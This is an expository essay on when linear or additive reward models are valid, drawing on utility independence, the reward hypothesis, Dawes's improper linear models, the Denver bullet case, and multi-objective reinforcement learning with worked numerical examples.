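The friendship example is this formula with k₁ = k₂ = 0.2. The two coin flips differ in value by half the coefficient of the product, and in this example that difference is 0.3. So for a multilinear utility, the best-and-worst comparison is enough to show whether two attributes are additive.

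If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…(1 + kkₙuₙ).

In the friendship example k is 15, and the formula becomes 1 + 15U = (1 + 3u₁)(1 + 3u₂). With more attributes, the coefficient of each pair uᵢuⱼ is kkᵢkⱼ, so the same k appears in every interaction. If the kᵢ are positive, all pairs must interact in the same direction, so the form cannot represent someone for whom accuracy and brevity reinforce each other while politeness and brevity partly replace each other.

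With each attribute and the total utility scaled from 0 to 1, the numbers of free constants are:

| Form | n attributes | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | n − 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Multiplicative | n | 5 | 10 |
| Multilinear | 2ⁿ − 2 | 30 | 1,022 |

Each form also needs a curve for every attribute, unless the designer assumes the curves are straight lines. Allowing one interaction shared by all attributes therefore adds only one constant, so simplicity is a poor reason to exclude it. Allowing every possible interaction quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Bacchus and Grove propose a middle option that gives interacting attributes a joint function and calculates the total as a sum of such functions. If only friendship and fun interact, only that pair needs a joint function.

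These conditions can be checked. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, shows that n assumptions suffice for the multiplicative or additive form, each involving only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one. However, Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) observes that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) reports the impression that decision analysts often assume utility independence for every group of attributes. A sum may still predict judgments well when independence fails, but it is then an approximation and needs a different justification.

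*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that if attributes are utility independent and utility has no upper or lower limit, either the additive form holds or preferences over some attributes reverse. In U = u₁ + u₂ + ku₁u₂, for example, an extra unit of u₁ adds 1 + ku₂. If k is positive, raising u₁ therefore lowers U whenever u₂ is below −1/k. This argument could matter for money, where losses and gains may both be very large, but it doesn't support adding accuracy and brevity scores that run from 0 to 1.

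### Complements, thresholds and vetoes

A sum can account for the interaction between friendship and fun if fun with friends is added as a feature. But the original sum was still wrong, and the designer must again know which attributes interact. The new feature also makes the gamble test harder to apply, because Fishburn's coin-flip theorem assumes that every combination of levels is possible, and nobody can have fun with friends while having no fun.

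Whether a safety threshold is additive depends on what happens below it. Suppose a company gives an answer its brevity score and subtracts 10 if accuracy is below 0.8. This is additive because the penalty depends only on accuracy, even though it is abrupt. Both coin flips are worth −4.5, and the briefer of two inaccurate answers still scores higher. If inaccuracy instead makes brevity worthless, as in the threshold form in the table, the value of brevity depends on accuracy, so no additive form is correct.

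A veto works like that second kind of threshold, and is commonly written as the product a × b. Strictly speaking, the product fails even utility independence, because a person who prefers better odds of accuracy whenever brevity is positive becomes indifferent to those odds when brevity is zero. The friendship example has no veto, since friendship without fun is still worth 0.2.

Sometimes "veto" means absolute priority, where outcomes are ranked by accuracy first and brevity only breaks ties. Fishburn shows that an additive utility can represent this ranking when there are finitely many outcomes, by giving accuracy a large enough weight. This is impossible if accuracy varies continuously, because every increase in accuracy would have to add at least as much utility as the whole range of brevity. There are infinitely many such increases between 0.8 and 0.9, so the difference in utility between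 them would have to be infinite.

Absolute priority for accuracy is even harder to represent when the choices are gambles. With a penalty of 10 for inaccuracy, a 5% chance of an inaccurate answer lowers the expected reward by 0.5, which a brief enough answer can make up for. Someone who would refuse even the smallest chance of inaccuracy violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires some probability at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain outcome, so no utility function of any shape represents that person's preferences over gambles.

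Limits on average safety cause a related problem. Suppose a company wants the highest average performance, subject to an average safety margin of at least zero:

| Option | Performance | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Mixing each with C on a coin flip gives performance 2.5 and margin 0.5 for A, and performance 5 and margin 0 for B, so the company prefers the mixture containing B. This reversal is inconsistent with expected utility, because both mixtures add C in the same proportion. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that such constraints can violate both continuity and the independence axiom, which rules out these reversals. A more flexible reward model wouldn't help here, so the company has to impose the limit separately.

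### Adding rewards over time

Adding up rewards over the steps of a task also assumes additivity, but across time rather than across attributes. Fishburn's dinner and income examples are both counterexamples to this assumption. A model that scores a whole answer once doesn't need the assumption within that answer.

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues work out when this is true. They start from preferences over gambles on histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

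- completeness, meaning that the person can compare any two gambles
- transitivity
- independence
- continuity

These four already guarantee a utility u for every history. They also guarantee a reward for each step, if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, since it can simply be the change in u that the step brings. Most of reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the undiscounted case, take any step t and any two histories h₁ and h₂. The person must be indifferent between these coin flips:

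- t followed by h₁, or h₂ alone
- t followed by h₂, or h₁ alone

The chance of t is the same in each flip, as are the chances of h₁ and h₂. Only the pairing differs, as in the gamble test for attributes. With a discount γ, the history that starts with t has probability 1/(1 + γ) and the other has γ/(1 + γ), instead of one half each.

The proof that this gives a sum is short. Let h₂ be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of t on its own r(t). Indifference then gives

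u(t followed by h₁) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h₁).

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences with such a reward satisfy all five axioms.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Another is to choose between two actions in each of two situations, using a different action in each. A Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both situations, so using the same action twice is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors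 with equal probability the only optimal policy.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became more different. Random sets of policies are not much like human goals, so these shares are weak evidence of how often Markov rewards fail to express real tasks. The paper's linear program is more useful in practice because, for a known finite environment, it either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none.

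Bowling and colleagues reply that the task with two situations violates their fifth axiom. In another of these examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. Since both policies produce the same history, they deny that preferring one to the other is a preference about outcomes.

The usual remedy for a violation of the fifth axiom is to include more of the past in the state. For example, a reward can penalise turning if the state records the direction of the previous move, or favour variety in meals if it records last night's dinner. As with adding accuracy × brevity to the list of features, the designer must know what to add, which here means knowing which parts of the past matter.

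Richer states do not help with the other four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts the theorem but stresses that representing a goal as a reward rules out values that a person cannot compare or trade off. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts the theorem, and argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was not designed to cover. Completeness is the axiom most relevant to a designer. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. If a person neither prefers more of one to more of the other nor is indifferent between them, any single score, whether from a weighted sum or a neural network, imposes a ranking the person doesn't hold.

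## Why linear models with wrong weights predict well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that weighted sums predict well even when nobody has estimated the weights properly, and his argument does not require additive preferences. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model proper if a procedure such as regression has fitted its weights to the outcome, and improper if the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition, a random number generator or a decision to weight everything equally.

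One improper model predicted marital happiness by subtracting a couple's rate of arguing from their rate of lovemaking. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy ones did.

### Five comparisons with human judges

Dawes's main evidence is a set of five studies, each of which predicts a number from a few measurements:

- **Diagnosis.** 29 clinical psychologists predicted whether doctors would later diagnose 861 psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test.
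- **Grades, Illinois judges.** 80 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from 10 measures, including test scores and peer ratings.
- **Grades, Oregon judges.** 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions.
- **Faculty ratings.** Oregon's admissions committee rated applicants, and the faculty later rated 111 of those admitted. The models used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.
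- **Ellipses.** People estimated the value of drawn ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness, and learned the right answer after each one.

The table gives correlations with the true outcome:

| Study | Judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
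| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The "linear model of the judges" is a regression fitted to the judges' predictions and then used in their place. It beat the judges in every study. Dawes at first thought the model kept the judges' expertise and removed their inconsistency. To check, he and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the signs. On average, the random weights predicted about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' weights seem to have contributed little beyond the signs.

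Equal weights did better still, beating the judges in all five studies and the regression in three of the four where Dawes reports one. The comparison with the admissions committee, .48 against .19, is weaker than it looks because the committee had changed its rating scale, and its figure therefore covers only 23 of the 111 students.

The diagnosis study is an exception that defenders of equal weights tend not to mention. In it, equal weights explained about 12% of the variance in the outcome, while regression explained 21%.

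### Why a sum can predict a product

In the ellipse study, Yntema and Torgerson set each ellipse's value at ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its levels of size, eccentricity and greyness. This formula consists only of interactions, so an ellipse with zero on two attributes is worth nothing however high the third is. Yet the equally weighted sum i + j + k correlated .97 with that value.

A short calculation shows why. Let m be the average level of each attribute, and write i = m + x, j = m + y and k = m + z. The value is then

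3m² + 2m(x + y + z) + (xy + yz + xz).

The middle term is an equally weighted sum. If the attributes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then m is 1/2 and each attribute has a variance of 1/12. The middle term then has a variance of 1/4, and the interactions have a variance of 1/48. The sum therefore accounts for 12/13 of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .96.

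The same calculation for accuracy times brevity gives a correlation of .93. It is this high because most randomly drawn pairs of answers differ in overall level, and the sum reflects that difference. But the sum is no help in choosing among answers with the same total, such as the long, middling and curt answers compared earlier, whose products differ.

The result also depends on where zero falls on the attributes' scale. If the attributes ran from −1 to 1, m would be 0, the middle term would vanish, and the sum would have no correlation with the value. Extra size would then raise the value of some ellipses and lower that of others.

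Dawes's condition for avoiding this is conditional monotonicity, meaning that more of an attribute predicts a better outcome whatever the levels of the other attributes. This is much weaker than additive independence because it allows the value of accuracy to depend on brevity, as long as accuracy never becomes harmful. An attribute that is good only up to a point, such as a driver's speed, can also meet the condition if it is recoded as described earlier.

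Measurement error also makes linear models look better. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, considers an outcome that is good only if two attributes both pass a cut-off. With perfect measurements, the boundary between good and bad cases is a right-angled corner. As measurement error grows, the best boundary becomes a curve and approaches a straight line. This is because a case that barely passes on one attribute may really have failed, and a very high measurement on the other attribute partly compensates by making failure on that attribute less likely.

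If a company's users insist on both accuracy and brevity, a weighted sum of noisy ratings may still predict their approval well. The relationship looks linear because noise in the ratings smooths out the sharp bend that this requirement creates, not because users value the two qualities that way. With less noisy ratings, the bend would reappear and the weighted sum would fit worse.

When equal weights predict almost as well as fitted weights, the linear form may still be wrong. In *Robustness of equal weights*, Cook lists several possible explanations for such a near tie. The weights may not matter much, the relationship may be non-linear, or the model may lack an important predictor. In the last two cases, even the best linear fit could be poor.

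### The flat maximum

If a linear model has the right attributes with the right signs, its accuracy falls slowly as the weights move away from their best values. Dawes calls this a flat maximum. Suppose a single predictor correlates .71 with the outcome, and both are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The best weight is then .71, and the average squared error is about .50. A weight that is off by .3 in either direction adds .3², or .09, to that error. Small mistakes add very little because the added error is the square of the mistake in the weight.

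*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) extends this to k uncorrelated attributes, where the squared errors add up. If the true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75 and the designer sets them all to .5, Wainer calculates an average loss of k/96 of the outcome's variance. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) mentions that this estimate contains errors. One error is in Wainer's integral, which leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. That density is 2, so the correct average is k/48. For two attributes, the loss is about 4% of the variance instead of 2%, which is still modest.

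Wainer concludes that unequal weights are rarely worth using when the only goal is prediction. This seems too strong given the diagnosis study, where equal weights explained just over half of the variance that regression could explain.

### Why fitted weights can be worse than equal ones

The flat maximum explains why equal weights come close to the best ones. Regression estimates its weights from a sample, and chance features of the sample throw the estimates off. Equal weights are biased but have no variance, so they can predict better than regression.

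Suppose the true weights on two uncorrelated standardised attributes are .4 and .2. Setting both to .3 adds .1² + .1² = .02 to the average squared error, however many cases the designer has. The noise in the outcome has a variance of .8, so estimating the weights by regression on n cases adds roughly 2 × .8/n to the same error. Regression therefore needs about 80 cases to predict as well as equal weights. If the true weights are .5 and .1, equal weights add more error, and regression needs only about 19 cases to match them.

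Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per attribute to predict new data better than equal weights do. His studies fit this fairly well. Equal weights predicted better in the grades data, which had 9 students per measure, while regression predicted better in the diagnosis data, which had 78 patients per score.

Statisticians would call equal weights an extreme form of regularisation, which pulls estimates towards a fixed value to reduce their variance. Minimally Sufficient's blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018) makes this point and objects to blanket criticism of regression, because the advantage of simple weights comes from having few and noisy data. Less extreme regularisation, such as ridge regression, can pull the weights part of the way, so that they still depend partly on the data.

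Estimated weights sometimes need an enormous amount of data to beat equal weights. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) cites a 2009 finance paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, which estimated that an investor with 50 assets would need about five centuries of data before the supposedly optimal portfolio reliably beat equal shares. A reward model with a handful of attributes usually has much more data per weight. The HelpSteer2 project described earlier had about 21,000 rated answers and five attributes, or more than 4,000 answers per attribute. With overall preference judgments on that many answers, estimation error would be a poor reason to use equal weights.

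Immunity to sampling error is only a limited reason to prefer an unweighted sum, because the product a × b and the minimum of a and b have no weights to estimate either. Scarce data are a reason to choose a form with few free parameters, but they do not show which of those forms has the least bias.

### What the designer has to know already

Improper models need no outcome data, but they need a good deal of knowledge. Dawes explains their success by arguing that experts are good at choosing what to measure and bad at combining the measurements. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated how severe the disease was. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features the doctors had coded predicted survival when Einhorn put them into a regression.

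So the designer must have the right attributes and know the sign of each one's weight. Reversing one sign can hurt predictions far more than getting the sizes of the weights wrong. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero. Wainer advises leaving out any attribute whose sign is in doubt.

The attributes also need comparable scales. Applicants' test scores ran from about 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would have made grades irrelevant. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation fixes this, but it doesn't correct skew. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them beat the linear models of their own judgments. Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the data after transforming the skewed ratios to a normal distribution,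 and then 72% of the models beat the officers. The transformation reversed the result by changing the model's shape, since it applied a curve to each ratio before adding them up.

Wainer adds the further condition that the attributes correlate positively with one another once each is scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome. The diagnosis study may have gone wrong because it didn't meet this condition. Dawes notes that patients were more likely to be psychotic if they scored higher for schizophrenia and paranoia and lower for depression. If badly disturbed patients tended to score high on all three, then reversing the depression score would make it correlate negatively with the other two.

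### When attributes trade off against each other

Suppose X and Y each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. One designer scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The covariance of the two scores is

2 + ρ + 4ρ + 2 = 4 + 5ρ,

and each score has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4ρ = 5 + 4ρ. The correlation between the scores is therefore (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ).

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two scores |
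|---|---|
| .5 | .93 |
| 0 | .80 |
| −.5 | .50 |
| −.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 |

Dawes gives the figure of .80 for uncorrelated attributes and says that the insensitivity to weights seems to hold as long as the correlations are not negative. When the attributes have strong negative correlations, the maximum is no longer flat, and two designers who agree on the attributes and the signs of their weights can produce opposite rankings.

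McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that negative correlations between attributes are normal when the purpose is to choose. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Nobody who agrees on the signs of the weights would choose a dominated option, so only the remaining options, called the Pareto front, need a score. With two attributes, X and Y, an option on the front that is better than another on X must be worse on Y, so the two rankings are exact opposites. This holds even if X and Y are positively correlated across all the options. The long, middling and curt answers are an extreme case, with a correlation of exactly −1.

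With more attributes the effect is spread out, because small losses on several attributes can offset a gain on one. The average correlation among k attributes cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −.14 for eight attributes. Even a small negative average correlation can make equal weights predict poorly. McClelland applies a bound derived by Einhorn and Hogarth, in which the squared correlation between the equally weighted score and the true one can be as low as (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, where ρ is the average correlation among the attributes. For eight attributes with ρ = −.11, equal weights could account for as little as 3% of the variation in the true score.

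Selection can have the same effect in prediction. A university that admits people on their combined test scores and grades rejects most applicants who are weak on both, so admitted students with lower grades tend to have higher test scores. Dawes mentions this negative correlation as one reason predictions of success among admitted students are so poor.

McClelland calculates the share of the best available value that a designer gets with the wrong weights, assuming that the true reward is linear. Correlations over a whole set of options don't measure this loss from a bad choice. Suppose the Pareto front is a quarter circle, X² + Y² = 1, and the true weights are .75 and .25. The best option is (.95, .32), worth .79. With equal weights, the designer chooses (.71, .71), worth .71, and loses 10%. With the weights reversed, the designer loses 40%.

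The loss depends heavily on the shape of the front. If it bulges so far outwards that some option is nearly best on both attributes, equal weights lose at most about 8% whatever the true weights are. On a nearly straight front, they can lose 47%. McClelland, like Stillwell and Edwards, recommends asking people to rank the attributes by importance and setting the weights from the ranks. This is much easier than eliciting exact weights and avoids most of the loss.

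Dawes anticipated a version of this objection, arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the better options from a set, so a good ranking is what matters, and a correlation reflects that well. This is reasonable for a department that admits half its applicants, but less convincing for a single choice. Stillwell and Edwards gave eight imaginary cars random scores on four attributes, then removed four cars that others dominated. With true weights of .4, .4, .1 and .1, the best remaining car was worth 78.7. The car that scored highest under equal weights was worth 65.1, a loss of 17%. Yet the two sets of scores for the four cars had a correlation of .90, because both put the same two cars far ahead of the others. The same problem arises for a system that searches for the highest-scoring answer.

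Equal weights can lead to the same choice as more accurate weights. Stillwell and Edwards also reanalysed seven desegregation plans for Los Angeles schools, none of which dominated another. Equal weights ranked the plans less accurately than weights based on importance ranks, but every method put the same plan first.

In an unpublished 1973 simulation that Stillwell and Edwards report, David Seaver varied both the weights and the formula used to score 1,000 options on five attributes. Of these options, 100 were undominated. Scores with weights of 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1 had a correlation of .75 with equal-weight scores across all the options, and .51 among the undominated ones. When the equal weights were replaced with 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which put the attributes in the right order, the correlation was .96 even among the undominated options. Stillwell and Edwards conclude that the choice between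 additive and multiplicative formulas mattered little, which is fair for most of the formulas Seaver compared. But the two formulas that agreed least had a correlation of only .50 among the undominated options, close to the .51 for equal weights.

### The Denver bullet case

Dawes's best-known practical example is a dispute in Denver in 1974. The police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they thought would be better at stopping someone from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets would cause worse injuries.

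Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated value judgments from ballistics. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it.

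This was a success, but it is little evidence for equal weights. The new bullet was better than the standard one on every measure, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Most of the benefit came from deciding what to measure and measuring it. Dawes himself notes that only eight bullets were on the Pareto front, and that one of them would have scored highest under any weighting.

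The weights matter a great deal for choosing among those eight. McClelland reanalysed the ratings of 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness and severity of injury, since the experts' ratings of injury and of harm to bystanders almost coincided. With both attributes scored so that higher is better, their correlation was −.98. A linear score could choose only three bullets:

| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Stopping effectiveness of the chosen bullet | Avoidance of injury |
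|---|---|---|
| 0 to .33 | 0 | 1 |
| .33 to .54 | .28 | .86 |
| .54 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the second bullet scores highest, but raising the weight on stopping effectiveness from .50 to .55 puts the most injurious of the three first. The switch hardly matters in a linear model, because the two bullets have almost the same score near the switching point. But policymakers who regarded the worst injuries as unacceptable would see a large difference between them. If the two scores were multiplied, for instance, the first and third bullets would both score zero.

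The other five bullets on the front cannot rank first under any linear weights, for the same reason that the middling answer never ranks strictly first. If Denver's policymakers wanted one of those five as a compromise, Hammond and Adelman could have found it only with a different functional form.

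## Maximising a linear reward when returns diminish

Five of the eight undominated bullets in Denver were compromises that could not rank first under any linear weights. When returns diminish, compromises are often the best options, so a system that maximises a linear reward can routinely miss them, even if that reward predicts the true one almost perfectly.

### Ten hours for two subjects

Suppose a tutoring system schedules *a* hours of maths and *b* hours of reading for a pupil's week, and the true reward is √*a* + √*b*. The first hour of either subject adds 1 to the reward, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.16. The designer doesn't know the true reward and uses the model 0.51*a* + 0.49*b*.

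The designer tests the model on past weeks, in which the hours spent on each subject varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. Over that range, √a and a have a correlation of .98, and so do the true reward and the model's score. The model is excellent by the standards of the prediction studies described above.

Now the pupil has 10 hours in total, and the system maximises the model's score. Each hour of maths adds 0.51 and each hour of reading adds 0.49, however many hours the pupil has already done, so the system assigns 10 hours of maths and no reading. This plan scores 5.1, against 5.0 for an even split. But its true reward is √10 ≈ 3.16, which is 29% less than the 2√5 ≈ 4.47 from an even split, the true optimum. All maths and all reading are the two worst ways to use the 10 hours, and a random split would give 4.22 on average.

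The test missed this because the past weeks, like the ellipses described earlier, differed mainly in their overall level. Among plans that use exactly 10 hours, the model's score, 4.9 + 0.02a, rises steadily with the hours of maths, a. The true reward is the same for a hours of maths as for 10 − a, so its correlation with the model's score is exactly zero across evenly spread splits. Without the shared budget, the model's score and the true reward would both be highest at 10 hours of each subject, and the wrong shape would do no harm.

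The loss grows with the number of attributes. With n subjects and a budget of B hours, the linear model's optimum puts every hour into one subject and yields a reward of √B. An even split yields n√(B/n) = √(nB), so the linear optimum gets only 1/√n of the achievable reward. That is half with four subjects and a fifth with 25. Yet over independent draws, an equally weighted sum has a correlation of .98 with the true reward for any n.

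The system's loss also depends on the shape of the true reward. If the true reward were a^0.9 + b^0.9, which is nearly linear, the corner would score only 7% below the optimum. If it were a × b, the corner would score zero. If returns increased, as in a² + b², the corner would be optimal.

### Small changes in the weights

Changing the weights on maths and reading from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 moves the plan from all maths to all reading. At exactly 0.5 each, every split gets the same reward. No weights make the even split the single best plan, so more data on the weights would not help.

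Wrong weights reduce the reward much less when the shape is right. A system that maximises 0.51√a + 0.49√b assigns 5.2 hours to maths and 4.8 to reading, and loses almost nothing. With weights as wrong as 0.7 and 0.3, it assigns about 8.4 and 1.6 hours and loses 7%.

The linear model does better when one attribute clearly matters more. If the true reward is 2√a + √b, the best plan is 8 hours of maths and 2 of reading, which gives a reward of 7.07. Spending all 10 hours on maths gives 6.32, which is 11% less. Corner solutions therefore lose the most reward when several attributes matter about equally, which is also when small errors in the weights determine which corner the system picks.

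### Linear for small changes

A defender of linear rewards can reply that any smooth reward is nearly linear over a small enough range. For a small change d from a starting point x,

R(x + d) ≈ R(x) + g · d,

where g contains the slopes of R at x. The error is at most ½M‖d‖², where M bounds how sharply R curves between the two points. Halving the change halves the predicted gain but divides the bound on the error by four. So if the predicted gain isn't zero, a small enough step in that direction really is an improvement.

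Suppose the pupil's current plan is 8 hours of maths and 2 of reading, worth 4.24. The slopes there are 1/(2√8) = 0.18 for maths and 1/(2√2) = 0.35 for reading, so a linear model with these weights predicts a gain of about 0.18 for every hour moved from maths to reading.

| Hours moved to reading | New plan | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (7.5, 2.5) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (7, 3) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
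| 3 | (5, 5) | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 6 | (2, 8) | 1.06 | 0 |
| 8 | (0, 10) | 1.41 | −1.08 |

The linear model gives the right direction but no stopping point, so a system that maximises it moves all 8 hours and ends up worse off than when it started.

The approximation is also worst in the corners. Moving an hour from reading to maths lowers the true reward by 0.02 at (5, 5) but by 0.84 at (9, 1), because the slope of √b grows without limit as b approaches zero. No finite M holds at the corner, so the error bound does not apply to the plan that the system chooses.

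The defence therefore works only if something keeps the system near the point where the designer estimated the weights, or if the designer keeps re-estimating them. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) takes the second approach. At each round, its algorithm computes the slopes of a curved utility at the current policy's average results, uses those slopes as linear weights, and finds the policy that maximises the weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the remaining shortfall in utility shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds. In the tutoring example, a method like this would approach the even split. But computing the slopes requires knowing the curved utility, and a designer who doesn't know it would have to collect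 new judgments near each new policy.

A system can also leave the safe region gradually, just by searching harder. Suppose it draws random plans, uniformly from all those that use at most 10 hours, and keeps the one with the highest value of 0.51a + 0.49b. The average true reward of the plan it keeps is:

| Plans drawn | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 |
| 16 | 4.14 |
| 512 | 3.89 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 |
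| No limit | 3.16 |

Among 16 plans, the one with the highest score usually uses nearly all the available time, which is a real improvement. Among 100,000, thousands use nearly all of it, and the highest-scoring of these has extra maths. The grade-school mathematics experiment described earlier showed the same rise and fall, but in the tutoring example the wrong shape alone causes it, without any unusual inputs that make the model's scores unreliable.

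### Convex and Pareto coverage sets

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies the general form of this problem. The system receives one reward per objective at each step, so a policy π has a vector of expected totals, V(π). If the objectives are the features of a reward model, these totals are the feature expectations from apprenticeship learning. A utility function combines the totals into one number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear utilities as by far the most popular choice.

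Designers use a linear utility partly for convenience, because it lets them combine the objectives at each step and use any standard algorithm. This doesn't work when the utility is a curved function of the totals.

If nobody knows the utility during training, the system can learn a set of policies and leave the choice until later. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define two such sets:

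- A **convex coverage set** contains, for every set of positive weights, at least one policy that maximises w · V(π). It is enough if the utility is linear and only the weights are unknown.
- A **Pareto coverage set** consists of policies on the Pareto front and contains, for every possible policy, one that is at least as good on every objective. It is enough for any utility that never falls when an objective improves.

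Their example is a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. Two of them have one mineral each, and the third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third place because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third place scores 4 under any linear weights that sum to 1, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. The third place therefore belongs to no convex coverage set, although it belongs to every Pareto coverage set. With a utility of √a + √b, where a and b are the yields of the two minerals, it is worth 4 and the other two are worth about 3.16 each.

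Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much linear weights miss. In their first environment, a submarine looks for treasure, and more distant treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. There are 10 Pareto-optimal solutions, and the Pareto front bends inwards, so intermediate solutions lie below the line between the extremes. They trained a system with each of 11 evenly spaced linear weightings, from one extreme to the other. The runs found two solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. An algorithm that learns a set of undominated policies at once found nine.

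Hypervolume, a common measure of success, showed little of this difference. It is the area of outcomes, down to a fixed reference point, that at least one of the solutions found matches or beats. The two extreme solutions covered 97% of the area that all 10 would cover. A researcher who looked only at hypervolume would think the linear weights had done well, even though they had found no compromise solutions.

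Shah and Jeewa also tried a curved form, Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In theory this can reach compromises that linear weights cannot, but it found only three of the 10 treasures. In a second environment, with three objectives and an unknown front, it did worse than linear weights, with a hypervolume of 49 against 71. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another curved form produced a training signal too noisy for a standard algorithm. So a learning system may not find the right compromise even when the reward's form can represent it.

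In some problems the shape of the utility hardly matters, because the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses two objectives to search for better harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent. On one coding benchmark, early rounds produced only two undominated harnesses, and in the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any linear reward with positive weights would have ranked it first.

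### Randomising between policies

The mining company could also flip a coin between the two specialised sites. Its average yield would be (5, 5), which is more of both minerals than the mixed site's (4, 4). More generally, choosing at random between two policies can give any point on the line between their average results, depending on the odds, and this fills in any inward bend in the front.

Roijers and colleagues conclude from this that, if randomising is acceptable, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to build a Pareto coverage set, even for non-linear utilities. The larger set is necessary only if the utility may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. Alternating between actions over time can have the same effect as randomising. In an example they adapt from White, three actions yield rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. Alternating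 between the first two gives a higher return on both objectives than always taking the third, as long as the discount factor is above 0.5.

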